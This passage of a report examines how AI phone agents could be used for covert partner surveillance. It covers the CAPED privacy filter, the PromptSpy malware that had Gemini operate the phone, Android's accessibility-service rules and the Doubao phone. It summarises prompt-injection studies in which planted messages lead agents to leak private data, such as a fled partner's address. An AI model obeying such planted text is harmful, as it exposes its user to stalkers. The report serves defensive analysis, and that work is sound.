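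Sacks mentions a proposal to require phones to process chat logs and photo albums on the device instead of sending them to the cloud. Tom's message would then stay on Nadia's phone. This needs a model small enough to run on the phone but good enough to operate apps. Researchers have also tried a compromise, in which small models on the phone control what data goes to a large model in the cloud.

### Sending less of the screen

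In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a filter of this kind. CAPED sits between the phone's screen and the remote model, and removes private content that the task doesn't need before the screenshot leaves the phone. In the paper's example, a user tells the agent to "send a beach photo to Bob". Without the filter, the agent would send the provider recent chats, other people's names and any family photos next to the beach photo in the gallery.

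CAPED handles such a task as follows:

1. A small language model on the phone reads the instruction and lists what the agent will need: in the gallery app, a beach photo; in the messaging app, a person called Bob. It replaces Bob's name with a placeholder, so that the instruction doesn't give him away either.
2. At each new screen, CAPED checks which app is open and what kind of screen it is. This sets a starting rule. A settings page stays fully visible. On some private screens CAPED hides the pictures but leaves the text, and on others it hides both.
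3. It divides the screenshot into pieces of text, icons and images.
4. It compares the hidden pieces with the list from step 1. For text, it looks for a matching name or a related meaning. For an image, a model on the phone checks whether the picture shows what the task requires, in this case a beach.
5. It uncovers the pieces that match, puts placeholders where names would appear, and leaves the rest masked. Only this edited screenshot goes to the remote model, which chooses the next action.
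6. If the agent needs something that CAPED has masked, CAPED can reveal it temporarily and records that it did so.

The same photo can therefore be visible to the agent in one task and hidden in another. A filter that masked everything private would be simpler, but it would prevent the agent from choosing a private photo when a task requires one.

To measure the benefit, Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and checked how many someone could infer from what the agent had sent. They weighted the details differently and counted only runs in which the agent completed its task. With raw screenshots, the weighted leakage was 0.766 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing only the private text reduced it slightly, to 0.752, which fits Cen and colleagues' finding that much of the information lies in pictures and context. CAPED reduced it to 0.268, and the success rate on these tasks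 remained high at 92.9 per cent.

The drop in performance was clearer in a broader test. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, an agent built on the model GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 with raw screenshots and 64 with CAPED. A user would notice, since about one in six tasks that used to work would now fail.

Cen and colleagues tried simpler forms of masking on their own data and found the same trade-off. In their abstract, they claim to reduce profiling by up to 58 per cent with a performance loss of only about 8 per cent, but the table shows that these two figures come from different versions of the method.

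| Method | Reduction in private information | Loss in the agent's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues: mask private areas roughly | 17–26% fewer correct profile attributes | 27–34% fewer correct actions |
| Cen and colleagues: mask private screen elements one by one | 35–58% fewer | 15–20% fewer |
| Cen and colleagues: the same, but spare what the task needs | 31–47% fewer | 6–10% fewer |
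| Shen and colleagues: CAPED | 65% less weighted leakage | 17% fewer completed tasks |

The CAPED row is not directly comparable with the others, because an agent can choose one wrong action and still finish its task, or fail a long task because of a single mistake. Better models may lose less performance when private details are hidden. Wang and colleagues replayed recorded runs with those details covered and had another model rate how closely each agent kept to its original plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its plans most consistent, and on Android it came close to the researchers' pass mark of 3 out of 4. However, a bad plan has no consequences in a replay, so this is weaker evidence than a live test would provide.

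CAPED is also still a prototype, which Shen and colleagues evaluated in a test setup on a computer, not as a finished phone app. If it has no rule for a kind of screen, it treats the screen as public and shows everything on it. This keeps the agent working but could expose a private app that the developers had not thought of. Open-ended instructions, such as checking the latest order, also reveal more than a request for one named item does.

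Even a perfect version of CAPED would release Tom's suggestion, because Nadia's task depends on it, and CAPED cannot control what the provider does with it afterwards. It would hide her other contacts' messages. That protection depends on the person giving the instructions being entitled to the information. If someone else picked up Nadia's phone and told the agent to summarise her conversation with Tom, the whole conversation would count as necessary for the task.

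## How could a phone agent be used to monitor someone covertly?

Anyone who picks up Nadia's unlocked phone can ask her agent what Tom wrote. Watching her for weeks is harder, because the watcher has to get the answers without borrowing her phone each time. A partner could set up an agent on her phone and keep control of it, or read her own agent's answers through a shared account. A criminal could write malware that uses an AI model to operate the phone. Someone who has never touched the phone could also plant instructions where her agent will read them.

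Researchers have found malware that uses an AI model, and have repeatedly manipulated agents in tests. The evidence that someone could be monitored through an agent their partner set up, or through a shared account, comes from similar software and from how agents work.

### An agent that someone else sets up

Suppose Nadia's partner, Daniel, knows her passcode. Researchers who study partner abuse call someone like him a UI-bound attacker, meaning that he can open any of the phone's ordinary screens and menus but is limited to those. He would need the phone long enough to set up an agent and grant its permissions.

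If the agent acts only when someone speaks or types to it on the phone, Daniel learns nothing more until he picks the phone up again. If it accepts tasks from another device or runs them on a schedule, he could have it report on Nadia's chats, orders and appointments. She might notice an unfamiliar app, a new entry in the accessibility settings, or apps that open and scroll by themselves.

The closest evidence comes from automation apps, which carry out a fixed list of actions, called a recipe, at a set time or when something happens. A recipe might silence the phone when its owner arrives at work. No AI model chooses the steps. *Abusability of Automation Apps in Intimate Partner Violence* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined four of these apps, including Tasker for Android and Apple's Shortcuts, which comes with every recent iPhone.

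They tried to rebuild the functions of Flexispy, a commercial spyware product, using only recipes. With Shortcuts they reproduced 22 of 45 functions fully and nine partly. The Shortcuts version could track location, copy contacts, take photos and send files, but not record typing. With Tasker they reproduced eight of 13 functions on an Android phone with its normal restrictions in place. Ordinary iPhone apps cannot read each other's screens, so the Shortcuts result shows how much someone can collect without that access.

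Zhang and colleagues also ran a recipe that secretly uploaded a photo, and none of the six security apps they tried flagged it. Such apps look for malicious apps, and the automation app was legitimate. The phone also grants permissions to the automation app as a whole, so a recipe that Daniel adds later can use any permission Nadia approved for her own recipes. A phone agent's accessibility permission likewise covers any task, no matter who gives the instruction.

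Many recipes run in the background, however, whereas an agent that uses the accessibility service has to open apps on the visible screen. The study is therefore good evidence that someone who has a phone for a few minutes can set up a legitimate tool for surveillance, but weaker evidence that an agent could monitor the phone's owner unnoticed.

### An account that someone else can open

If Nadia already uses an agent, Daniel may not need to set anything up. With the password for the agent's account, or an old tablet still signed in to it, he may be able to read her requests and the agent's answers, as Doubao users found when bank balances appeared on their other devices. If the service keeps a history, he could also read about tasks from before he gained access.

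He would see only what Nadia had asked the agent about. If she uses it to book restaurants, he learns where she eats and with how many people. If she asks it to find a divorce lawyer or a flat, he learns her plans before she acts on them.

Nadia's phone would look and behave as usual. She might get an alert about a new sign-in or find the device in her account settings. According to *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), an article by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, Google lists the devices that are signed in to an account or were in the past few weeks. A family tablet on that list would not look suspicious.

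### Malware that uses a model to operate the phone

In February 2026, researchers at the security company ESET discovered PromptSpy, the first known Android malware to use generative AI while it runs. The malware uses Google's Gemini only to work out how to lock itself in the list of recent apps, which on some phones prevents a swipe from closing an app. The gesture for this varies between manufacturers, so a fixed sequence of taps would fail on many phones.

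PromptSpy sent Gemini the text and layout of the current screen to find out what to tap. It carried out Gemini's instructions through the accessibility service, then sent the new screen, and repeated this until Gemini's output indicated that the app was locked. Meanwhile, the phone's owner saw a loading screen. Phone agents use much the same process for ordinary tasks such as booking a table.

The app used ordinary code to spy on the phone's owner. This code let the operator watch the screen and control the phone remotely, take screenshots, record video of the screen and capture the PIN. It also placed invisible shapes over the buttons for removing the app, so that tapping them had no effect. The owner could still remove the app after restarting the phone in safe mode, which disables third-party apps.

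The developers had hard-coded the model and its instructions, so the operator could not ask Gemini to search or summarise Nadia's chats. A person would have had to look through the phone. A later program could use a model for this too, since the malware already has the screen text and a connection to the model, but ESET did not find a program that did so.

There is little evidence of victims. ESET found four samples of PromptSpy that someone in Argentina had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and three samples of a simpler predecessor uploaded from Hong Kong. ESET's security software had not detected PromptSpy on any phone. The malware may have been only a proof of concept, but it had been distributed through a website, already offline by then, which suggests that someone meant to use it. The app imitated the branding of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and ESET concluded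 that the motive was money.

PromptSpy was never on Google Play. Someone had to install it from elsewhere and turn on its accessibility service, which is also how people set up stalkerware. Daniel could do both on Nadia's phone if he obtained a similar program.

### Manipulating an agent that its owner trusts

Now suppose that Nadia has left Daniel and changed her passwords, but kept her phone number. He sends her a message that tells her agent to pass on her new address. When she asks the agent to summarise her messages, it reads this instruction and may treat it as part of her request. Daniel can attempt this attack, called prompt injection, without access to her phone, as long as he can get the agent to read his text. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of the same weakness, assumes that the attacker controls only ordinary posts, such as comments and profile texts.

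Several groups have measured how often agents obey planted text. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered parts of app screens that outsiders can normally write, such as posts and product descriptions. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) put instructions into emails, web pages, social posts, stored files and the output of other software. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) focused on agents that rely on the accessibility tree.

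| Study | What the researchers tested | What the planted text asked for | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Seven agents on 58 tasks in a simulated phone | Tapping the wrong thing, leaving the page or stopping early | 28.8% on average, with text written by people |
| Chen and colleagues | Six agents on 142 tasks in simulated phones | Seven kinds of harm, including disclosure of private information | 40.4–66.9%, depending on the agent |
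| Deivasigamani and colleagues | Two agent programs, each with two AI models, in 420 runs | Mostly looking up the phone's build number | 15.0–82.2%, depending on the program and model |

Chen and colleagues' test is the most relevant to surveillance because some of its attacks tried to extract private information. These attacks had a consistently high success rate against most of the agents. Planted text in emails and text messages also worked well on the general-purpose models, and Daniel could send either. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the six at working across apps, but it also followed the planted text most often. Newer models have since replaced those in the test and may resist these attacks better.

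When Chen and colleagues added a warning to the agent's standing instructions telling the model Qwen3.5 not to trust what it read on the screen, the attacks' success rate fell from 51.6 to 37.0 per cent. However, the number of tasks in which the model resisted the attack but failed to do what the user had asked rose from 2 to 20.

Deivasigamani and colleagues' results depended heavily on the agent's design. With the same model, Qwen3.6, one program completed the attacker's task in 54.4 per cent of runs and the other in 15.0 per cent. The build number, which identifies the phone's software version, is a harmless stand-in for private data, and an agent that looks it up might still refuse to send private messages to a stranger. An attack also counted as successful if the number appeared in the agent's answer or logs. The answer normally goes to the phone's owner, so Daniel would still have to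 get the agent to send the information to him.

These success rates could be too low or too high for real life. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileProbe*, point out that a test with planted text in one fixed place may record an agent as safe only because it took another route and never saw the text. They therefore observed each agent's route before choosing where to put the text, in 83 attacks across 12 apps. This worked more often than the existing methods they compared it with. But they could run an agent repeatedly and improve the text after each failure. Daniel would usually not know which agent Nadia used or see what it did with his message.

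Nadia might see his strange message or a reply that she did not write, but she might also see nothing beforehand. Deivasigamani and colleagues included text that appears in the accessibility tree but not on the screen. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) tested five open-source agents on two ordinary phones, using screen content that a person could easily overlook. The second attack requires a malicious app on the phone, which Daniel could no longer install.

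The trick is better suited to obtaining a single fact than to continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring would require the trick to work repeatedly, and Nadia would have to keep giving the agent tasks that lead it to his text. But one success is enough to endanger someone who has fled an abusive partner if it reveals her address.

### What an agent would add to stalkerware

A stalkerware customer has to read through whatever the app collects, whereas an agent could answer a specific question, such as whether Nadia is planning to move out. AI models can do this kind of work, since the best one in Cen and colleagues' test inferred most of a user's private attributes from screenshots. But Daniel doesn't need an agent on her phone for this, because he could give a chatbot the messages that stalkerware had collected.

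A summary can also be wrong, as some of the inferences in that test were. A jealous partner who reads only the summary may never see the message the agent misinterpreted, and Nadia could suffer for something she did not write.

Agents handle unfamiliar apps better than conventional stalkerware does. Stalkerware code written for one app's screen, such as TheTruthSpy's for WhatsApp, can stop working when the layout changes. A model can work out the new layout from the labels and pictures, as Gemini did for PromptSpy. This advantage is smaller for recording text, which Cerberus could already do in any app. It matters more when the software has to navigate to something that isn't on the screen yet, such as an old conversation or an order from last month.

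An agent can also act as the phone's owner. It could answer a message in Nadia's name, cancel an appointment or change a setting. Automation apps can already do some of this, and Zhang and colleagues built a recipe that sent a message from the victim's account to the victim's contacts. A recipe sends text that someone wrote in advance, while an agent could read the conversation and write a fitting reply. These actions are also the most likely to expose the watcher. Tom may mention a reply that Nadia never wrote, and a message that the agent opens may no longer appear as unread. If the agent asks for approval before it sends anything, as Gemini aims to do, Nadia may see the request on her phone.

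An agent looks cheap for answering an occasional question but wasteful for constant recording. Stalkerware usually requires a monthly subscription, whereas Shortcuts is free, Tasker costs $3.49, and an assistant that comes with the phone may cost Daniel nothing extra. But an agent has to run its model at every step, so following everything Nadia does would mean processing a steady stream of screens, while stalkerware can copy text with a few lines of code.

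A phone agent's clearest advantage for covert monitoring is that it doesn't look like spyware. A stalkerware app called "Wi-Fi" that can read every message looks suspicious on close inspection, while a well-known assistant has a plausible reason for the same access. The phone's owner might assume that the assistant came with the phone, or that she had turned it on and forgotten. However, an established company has reasons to display notices and keep logs, and its model may refuse a request that is plainly about spying. Stalkerware makers design their products to avoid all of these obstacles.

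### Has anyone used an agent this way?

A brief search of research papers and news reports found no documented case of someone using a mainstream phone agent to monitor a partner. The search did not cover the monitoring of children or employees.

Automation apps are the closest precedent. Two members of Zhang's group volunteer at a clinic that has helped more than a hundred survivors of technology-enabled abuse in three years, and they have seen abusers use automation recipes against some of these clients. In one case, a recipe closed apps such as Google Maps whenever the survivor opened them. The recipe was probably first made for parents. According to UW-Madison (2025), the university where the clinic is based, the volunteers had often encountered spyware and stolen passwords before they discovered that some abusers used automation apps.

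Instructions for such misuse circulate openly. A post on the Chinese social network Weibo about tracking a partner's location with Shortcuts had more than 32.5 million views. Zhang and colleagues also checked 12,962 publicly available recipes and found 1,014 that someone could use to spy on or harass another person. Many of these may have a harmless purpose, and neither number measures how many people used a recipe against a partner.

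The lack of cases involving phone agents is only weak evidence that they are rare. The products are new, the security apps in Zhang and colleagues' test did not detect a malicious recipe, and a survivor who finds a familiar assistant on her phone has little reason to report it. Even common forms of abuse often go unrecorded. In November 2026 a German initiative against digital violence published a survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services, who estimated that 51 per cent of their recent consultations involved abuse through technology. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* that German police put the share of partner violence cases involving the internet at about 13 per cent. The two figures count different things, but the initiative warns that professionals can record only the forms of abuse they can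 recognise.

### Are passwords and stalkerware still easier?

The same survey gives the best reason to doubt that abusers need agents. For every 100 consultations that involved technology, the professionals mentioned access to the woman's accounts or devices 91.2 times and stalkerware 2.8 times. One consultation can include several mentions, so these are not percentages of cases, although Schwarzbeck presents such figures that way.

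The most common method, with 24.3 mentions, was to link the woman's messaging app to the abuser's own computer. This is a regular feature of such apps and takes little time to set up, and the abuser can then read her chats without touching the phone again. Using an agent would be more trouble for Daniel and give him less information. He would get a model's account of some messages instead of the messages themselves, and apps might move on Nadia's screen while the agent worked.

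Someone who wants to monitor a partner has many options besides a phone agent. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) notes that people who do this often already have access to shared devices and accounts. It also cites a survey of online shops that found more than 2,000 different devices someone could use to spy on a partner.

The survey's figures are estimates by professionals who chose to take part, and stalkerware is designed to escape notice, so the figure of 2.8 mentions may be too low. Even so, undetected stalkerware would have to be very common to close the gap. For a partner who knows the passcode, linking a chat account or using a stolen password is currently clearly easier than setting up an agent to spy.

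Stalkerware records more, and more reliably, than an agent would. But it costs money every month, the buyer has to install it from outside the app store, and some security scanners recognise it. An agent already on the phone avoids all three problems. If phone makers build in agents that can work in the background and take instructions from other devices, some abusers may find them easier to use than stalkerware.

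Shared accounts are still a risk even though passwords are easy to use, because a password can also open an agent's account. Daniel could use the password he already has to open that account and find answers about her messages, bookings and money that he would once have had to look for in several apps.

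## Do Android's restrictions on the accessibility permission cover AI agents?

Google can limit which agents use Android's accessibility service, though it can't stop someone from using a password they already know. Since 28 January 2026, Google Play has banned apps that use the service to plan and carry out actions on their own, which rules out most general-purpose phone agents. The ban applies only to apps on Google Play. An agent downloaded from a website faces weaker limits, and a phone maker's own assistant may not need the accessibility service.

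Android itself blocks most agents from using the accessibility service only when Advanced Protection Mode is on. This optional setting disables some functions to strengthen security. Neither the store's rules nor Android's own limits establish whether the person who approves an agent is the one whose messages it will read.

### Google Play's rules from 2017 to 2026

Google first tried to reserve the accessibility service for disabled users in November 2017. In an email quoted in Android Central's *Apps using Accessibility Services improperly could be removed from the Play Store*, it gave developers 30 days to explain to users how their apps used the permission to help people with disabilities. Otherwise, developers had to give up the permission or risk having their apps removed from the store.

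Many popular apps used the service for other purposes. LastPass, a password manager, used it to fill in logins, and Tasker used it to automate tasks. Weinstein (2017), in *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services*, objected that Google had not defined "disabilities". By 8 December Google had paused the deadline while it evaluated "responsible and innovative uses" of the service, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). ADTmag (2017) attributes the pause to developers who had explained their apps' other uses of the service.

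In 2021 Google tried again, with rules that let these apps stay. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* notes that by then many of their features could use other parts of Android instead. Under the resulting policy, Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, an app may declare itself an accessibility tool only if its main purpose is to support people with disabilities. Examples are screen readers, braille systems, and switch or voice controls for people with motor impairments. Assistants, automation tools, monitoring apps, password managers, antivirus apps and launchers (apps that replace the home screen) do not qualify.

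Apps that don't qualify can still use the service, but they have to meet more conditions. Since 3 November 2021, a developer whose app uses the service and is written for Android 12 or later has had to fill in a declaration and get Google's approval. An app that isn't an accessibility tool must also show a separate notice explaining what data it reads through the service and how it uses that data, and the user has to agree. As with stalkerware, the person who agrees is whoever sets up the app.

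Google announced the ban on autonomous use in October 2025. Its *Preview* of the new policy prohibits any use of the accessibility service that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google's reasons are that such an app can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. The ban was still in the policy text Google published in April 2026. *Policy Deadlines*, Google's list of policy changes, includes changes announced as late as 29 October 2026 and lists no change to the ban.

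The same policy forbids apps from using the service to prevent their own removal, except for parental controls and software that employers use to manage phones. PromptSpy used the service to prevent its removal, but the store's rules never applied to it.

### What counts as autonomous?

Google still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, in which a given event always triggers the same action. A Tasker recipe that silences the phone at work is therefore allowed. Nadia's agent instead uses a model to choose each tap based on what is on the screen.

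The ban describes apps that initiate, plan and execute actions, so the agent's developer could object that it doesn't apply when Nadia initiates every task. But Google also requires all automated actions to have "a narrow and clearly understood purpose". An assistant that books tables, answers messages and orders rides has no narrow purpose, so it would probably break Google's rules even if the ban didn't cover it. An app that uses a model for one small job, such as filling in a particular kind of form, is a harder case. Google's guidance has no example between the fixed script and the fully autonomous app, so its reviewers have to decide such cases.

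The ban's bigger weakness against covert monitoring is that it mainly restricts operating other apps, while a spy mostly wants to read the screen. Suppose an app records the text on Nadia's screen while she uses the phone, and a model summarises it, without the app ever operating another one. Google's wording also covers autonomous "decisions", which might include a model's choice of what to report, but the guidance doesn't explain the word. The app would still have to follow the rules on disclosure and Google Play's separate rules for monitoring apps.

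A fixed recipe that copies Nadia's new messages every evening would also pass the autonomy test, although it could break other rules. Zhang and colleagues reproduced spyware functions with recipes of this kind. The ban depends on whether a person or a model chooses the steps, which has little to do with whether the phone's owner knows about them.

Accessibility tools are exempt from the ban if they act autonomously for their core purpose of assisting people with disabilities. An agent designed to operate the phone for people who can't use their hands could therefore qualify. According to Google, a general voice assistant does not, even if it helps people with motor impairments in some situations. Developers who claim the exemption have to state which disabilities their app serves and who its users are, and provide a video of the app in use.

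Accessibility tools don't have to show the separate notice either. Google requires the notice from other apps because their reasons for using the service are not obvious to users. A blind person who installs a screen reader knows why it reads the screen. But she may not expect an AI agent to send the contents of her screen to a company's servers, and if someone else installed the agent, she may not know it is there.

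### Apps from outside Google Play

A developer whose agent Google rejects can offer it on a website, as the makers of Cerberus did after their app's removal. Google Play's policy then no longer applies, but Android itself limits what apps installed this way can do.

The oldest of these is restricted settings. According to Esper, which makes device management software, Google introduced it in Android 13 for apps installed from outside an app store. Android blocks such an app's accessibility service from being turned on until the person holding the phone allows restricted settings for that app. Google advises people to do so only if they trust the developer, and mentions apps for disabled people as legitimate ones that may need it.

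The first version of the limit had a loophole. Android Authority expected Android 15 to close it by checking both which program had installed an app and where the file came from. Android 15 extended the limit to other powerful permissions, such as drawing over other apps and seeing which apps someone uses. Android Authority reported that Google wrote the limit into the document that defines what a compatible Android phone must do, so it isn't just a feature of Google's own phones.

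Google has also tried to protect people from scammers who talk them through an installation. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) lists protections that, during a phone call, stop a user from granting accessibility permission or installing an app from outside a store. Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, stopped 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025, according to Android Authority. That number counts attempts Google considered risky, so it doesn't show how many people would have installed something harmful.

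These measures help when a stranger is deceiving the owner while she holds the phone. They do much less against Daniel, who knows what he is installing and can do it without a phone call.

The newest limit is developer verification, which requires Android developers to prove their identity and register their apps. Google says the requirement starts on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that it will apply worldwide from January 2027. It covers certified Android devices, meaning those Google has approved to run its apps and services.

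People will still be able to install unregistered apps after completing what Google calls the advanced flow, a series of steps with a 24-hour wait. Google says it designed this one-time process so that scammers can't rush a frightened person into installing an app. According to Android Authority, updates to unregistered apps also fail if someone later turns the advanced flow off. Installation from a connected computer through adb remains exempt.

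The wait may help Nadia, even though Google didn't design it for her. Someone who can borrow her phone only once, for a few minutes, could no longer install an unregistered app directly on it. Daniel lives with her, so he could finish the installation the next day. Nadia would have a day to notice the change, but she would notice only if she knew where to look or Android notified her.

Verification also establishes only who made an app, so a stalkerware company that presents its product as parental control could register under its real name. Registration might still make it harder for a banned company to return under a new brand, if Google connects the new brand to the old one and acts on it. The requirement burdens volunteers who publish free agents, and users of any agent whose maker doesn't register will have to go through the advanced flow.

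### What Android 17 changed

Advanced Protection Mode has existed since Android 16. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) reported that Google had begun testing, in an experimental release in February 2026, a version that limits the accessibility service. With the mode on, Android denied the permission to apps not labelled as accessibility tools and revoked it from any of those apps that already had it.

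In March, Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported that the limit was active in the second test version of Android 17. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) said it was live in "version 17.2" and that Google could now prevent the apps from installing. "Version 17.2" was probably a misreading of "Android 17 Beta 2", and the tests showed that Android withheld a permission, not that it blocked installation.

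Android 17 shipped with a limit that restricts the accessibility service to verified accessibility tools, but only for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode. Google announced the limit in *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), and Lee (2026) confirmed it on 1 October in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*. Lee lists two other features that only some Android 17 phones have, but the accessibility limit is available on all of them.

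These documents are less clear about what "verified" means. The 2026 overview refers to apps that "are not labeled as accessibility tools", while Lee refers to verified apps. Developers put the label in the app's files themselves. Google reviews the label for apps in its store, but doesn't explain how a phone checks an app from elsewhere. If the label alone were enough, malware developers could add it too.

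According to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, Advanced Protection Mode also blocks the installation of apps from unknown sources and updates to any already on the phone. This reduces the risk, but an app already installed from such a source could stay, and its label would still matter.

If Daniel had put an ordinary agent or a stalkerware app on Nadia's phone, she could cut off its accessibility access by turning on the mode, without first finding the app. This protects her more than any permission screen can. But neither Lee nor the help page mentions withdrawing other permissions, such as access to contacts or location.

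Daniel could also turn the mode off again, since this takes only a fingerprint, face or PIN, and he knows the PIN. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes a new pause function that turns the mode off for three hours and then back on automatically. This is safer for someone who wants to use a blocked app and might otherwise turn the mode off and forget to turn it back on. Organisations can now also turn the mode on by policy for the phones they manage, which could protect an employee's work phone but not her private one.

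### Four agents on one phone

How well these rules protect Nadia depends on which agent Daniel chooses, as the table shows for four kinds.

| Agent | Which rules apply | Who enforces them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant from Google Play | The autonomy ban, the declaration and the notice, if it uses the accessibility service | Google, through app review and removal from the store | The ban may not cover an app that only reads |
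| Open-source agent from a website | Restricted settings; developer verification, or the advanced flow with its 24-hour wait | Android on the phone | Anyone with the unlocked phone and enough time can approve it |
| Assistant preinstalled by the phone maker | Advanced Protection Mode, if it uses the accessibility service; none of these limits if it has another route | Mostly the phone maker | The maker can give it access that ordinary apps can't get |
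| Agent from Google Play for people with motor impairments | The exemption for accessibility tools, along with the store's rules on user data, malware and deception | Google, when it reviews the developer's declaration | It needs no separate notice and keeps its access in Advanced Protection Mode |

The general assistant is the easiest for Google to control, because Google can suspend the app or close the developer's account. But Google relies partly on the developer's declaration and video. If an agent's model runs in the cloud, its behaviour can also change after the review without any change to the app on the phone. Google requires developers to resubmit the declaration if they change how they use the service, but such a change may be hard for a reviewer to see.

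Anyone can inspect the open-source agent's code before installing it, or change the code, for example by removing the step where the agent asks for approval. Google doesn't review the modified version under its store policy, and developer verification doesn't apply to phones without Google's certification.

Google has restricted one route, the accessibility service, and not autonomous agents in general, as the preinstalled assistant shows most clearly. An assistant that holds INJECT_EVENTS or runs through Computer Control doesn't have to use the accessibility service, so the ban doesn't affect it. Google's help page for Advanced Protection Mode lists no limit on either route. In its March 2026 newsletter, weeks after the ban took effect, Google (2026) promoted AppFunctions and its own screen automation framework as ways for AI agents to act across apps.

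A phone maker can also use the accessibility service without the usual permission request. The Nanfang institute found that assistants on Chinese phones turned the service on without notifying the user. Google's store policy was little help there, because phones sold in mainland China generally come without Google Play.

The agent for people with motor impairments is the hardest case, because Google checks the app's purpose and not who uses it. Daniel could install it on Nadia's phone even if she had no disability. If the agent secretly sent him her messages, it would break the store's other rules. But if it only kept an ordinary history, and he read that on her phone, the app itself might comply with all of them. Requiring the phone's owner to install such an agent herself would not help, since some disabled people need a relative or carer to set it up.

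### Should the strict limit apply to everyone?

Google could apply the limit from Advanced Protection Mode to every Android phone. Malwarebytes argues for strictness by pointing to the many banking Trojans that do little more than exploit the accessibility service. The limit would not depend on the owner's judgement during a scam. It would be even more useful against covert monitoring, where the person who sees the warnings wants the app to work. Stalkerware would lose its usual way of reading chats on an ordinary phone, unless it could simply label itself an accessibility tool.

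The restrictions would harm many legitimate apps. Under Advanced Protection Mode on Android 17, Bitdefender's security app loses the functions that protect against dangerous websites, check chats and look for apps that behave unusually, so its customers have to choose between these functions and the mode. heise's *Android 17* warns that launchers, automation tools and customisation apps may become useless.

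Password managers would lose less than they would have in 2017, because Android 8 gave them a separate way to fill in logins, but any that still rely on the accessibility service for this would lose that function. Automation apps have no such substitute, so Tasker would lose some functions altogether.

The exemption protects disabled people who use apps designed for them, but many use ordinary apps. Someone with painful hands might rely on Tasker to save taps, or on a general assistant to write messages. Google's guidance now addresses part of Weinstein's objection by naming the main kinds of disability, including cognitive impairments. But Google still judges an app by its developer's intended purpose, so this person's need for the app doesn't qualify it for the exemption.

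Google could instead let disabled users exempt any app they need. It would then have to either ask for proof of a disability, which would be intrusive, or take users at their word, which would let a scammer tell a victim what to answer. A strict limit would also mean that only Google and the phone makers could offer general-purpose agents that need to operate other apps, at least until rivals can use Computer Control, as the European Commission has ordered.

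Android currently applies the strict limit only for people who turn on the mode, a compromise that spares most people these drawbacks. It suits a journalist who expects an attack and controls her own phone. Nadia may not suspect anything, so she has no reason to turn it on. A strict limit for everyone, with exceptions in the phone's settings, would protect her by default, but Daniel could grant an exception as easily as she could. It would help her only if Android also told her about the exception later, when he was no longer holding the phone.

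## What changes when the agent is built into the operating system?

A phone maker can give an agent its access before anyone buys the phone. Daniel would then not need to install an app or turn on an accessibility service, and Nadia would find nothing unfamiliar in her settings. A built-in agent can also work in the background, so she might not see her apps open and scroll. But the maker also controls the system's notices and stop buttons, and can make them harder to hide than those of an ordinary app.

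ByteDance's Doubao agent had access to almost everything on its phone. Google limits its own assistant, Gemini, to a few apps at a time, but the European Commission has ordered Google to let rival assistants work the same way from 2027.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the phone in China in early December 2025, as a limited edition called the Nubia M153. Sacks describes it as the first smartphone with an AI agent embedded in its operating system. The agent could see the screen and the content of every app. It also had the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which let it tap and type anywhere without the accessibility service.

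Within days, many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone, including Taobao (shopping), Alipay (payments) and WeChat (messages, payments and bookings). WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls.

The industry expert cited earlier said ByteDance's server did not keep the images of the screen, but a user's video showed a bank balance appearing on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. Others who tried it also found digital yuan wallets and investment accounts. The original video has disappeared, but Sacks found a screen recording of it on the social network Little RedNote.

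The cause is still unclear. If Doubao copied images of the screen as well as its written answers, a second device could also show whatever appeared on the screen while the agent worked, such as a list of chats. A bank may require a fingerprint to open its app, but once the agent has copied a balance out of the app, that copy is only as safe as the Doubao account.

Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, warns more generally that people who want convenience let one agent gather information that used to be scattered across many apps, often without realising it.

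### Why did the apps block it?

The banks had a real security problem because, according to Sacks, they could not tell the agent's actions from the user's. If a planted message misled the agent into making a payment, the bank would see what looked like an ordinary payment by its customer. WeChat could evidently recognise the phone, but that is easier than working out whether the user or the agent made a particular tap.

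Defenders of the phone thought the app companies were protecting their own business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". WeChat and Alipay are each designed to offer many services and keep users inside the app. If people order food by talking to Doubao instead, the apps lose traffic, data and advertising revenue to ByteDance.

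The apps' treatment of other agents gives some support to this view. A few weeks before the Doubao phone came out, WeChat users reported that Tencent, which owns the app, might have blocked Huawei's agent from starting calls. Alipay has built its own portal through which AI agents can order food and use financial services, so it accepts agents when it sets the terms. Setting the terms also lets Alipay check what an agent does, so the portal fits the security explanation too.

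Both motives probably played a part. If Tencent and ByteDance came to an agreement, the agent could read WeChat messages again with no change needed to its access.

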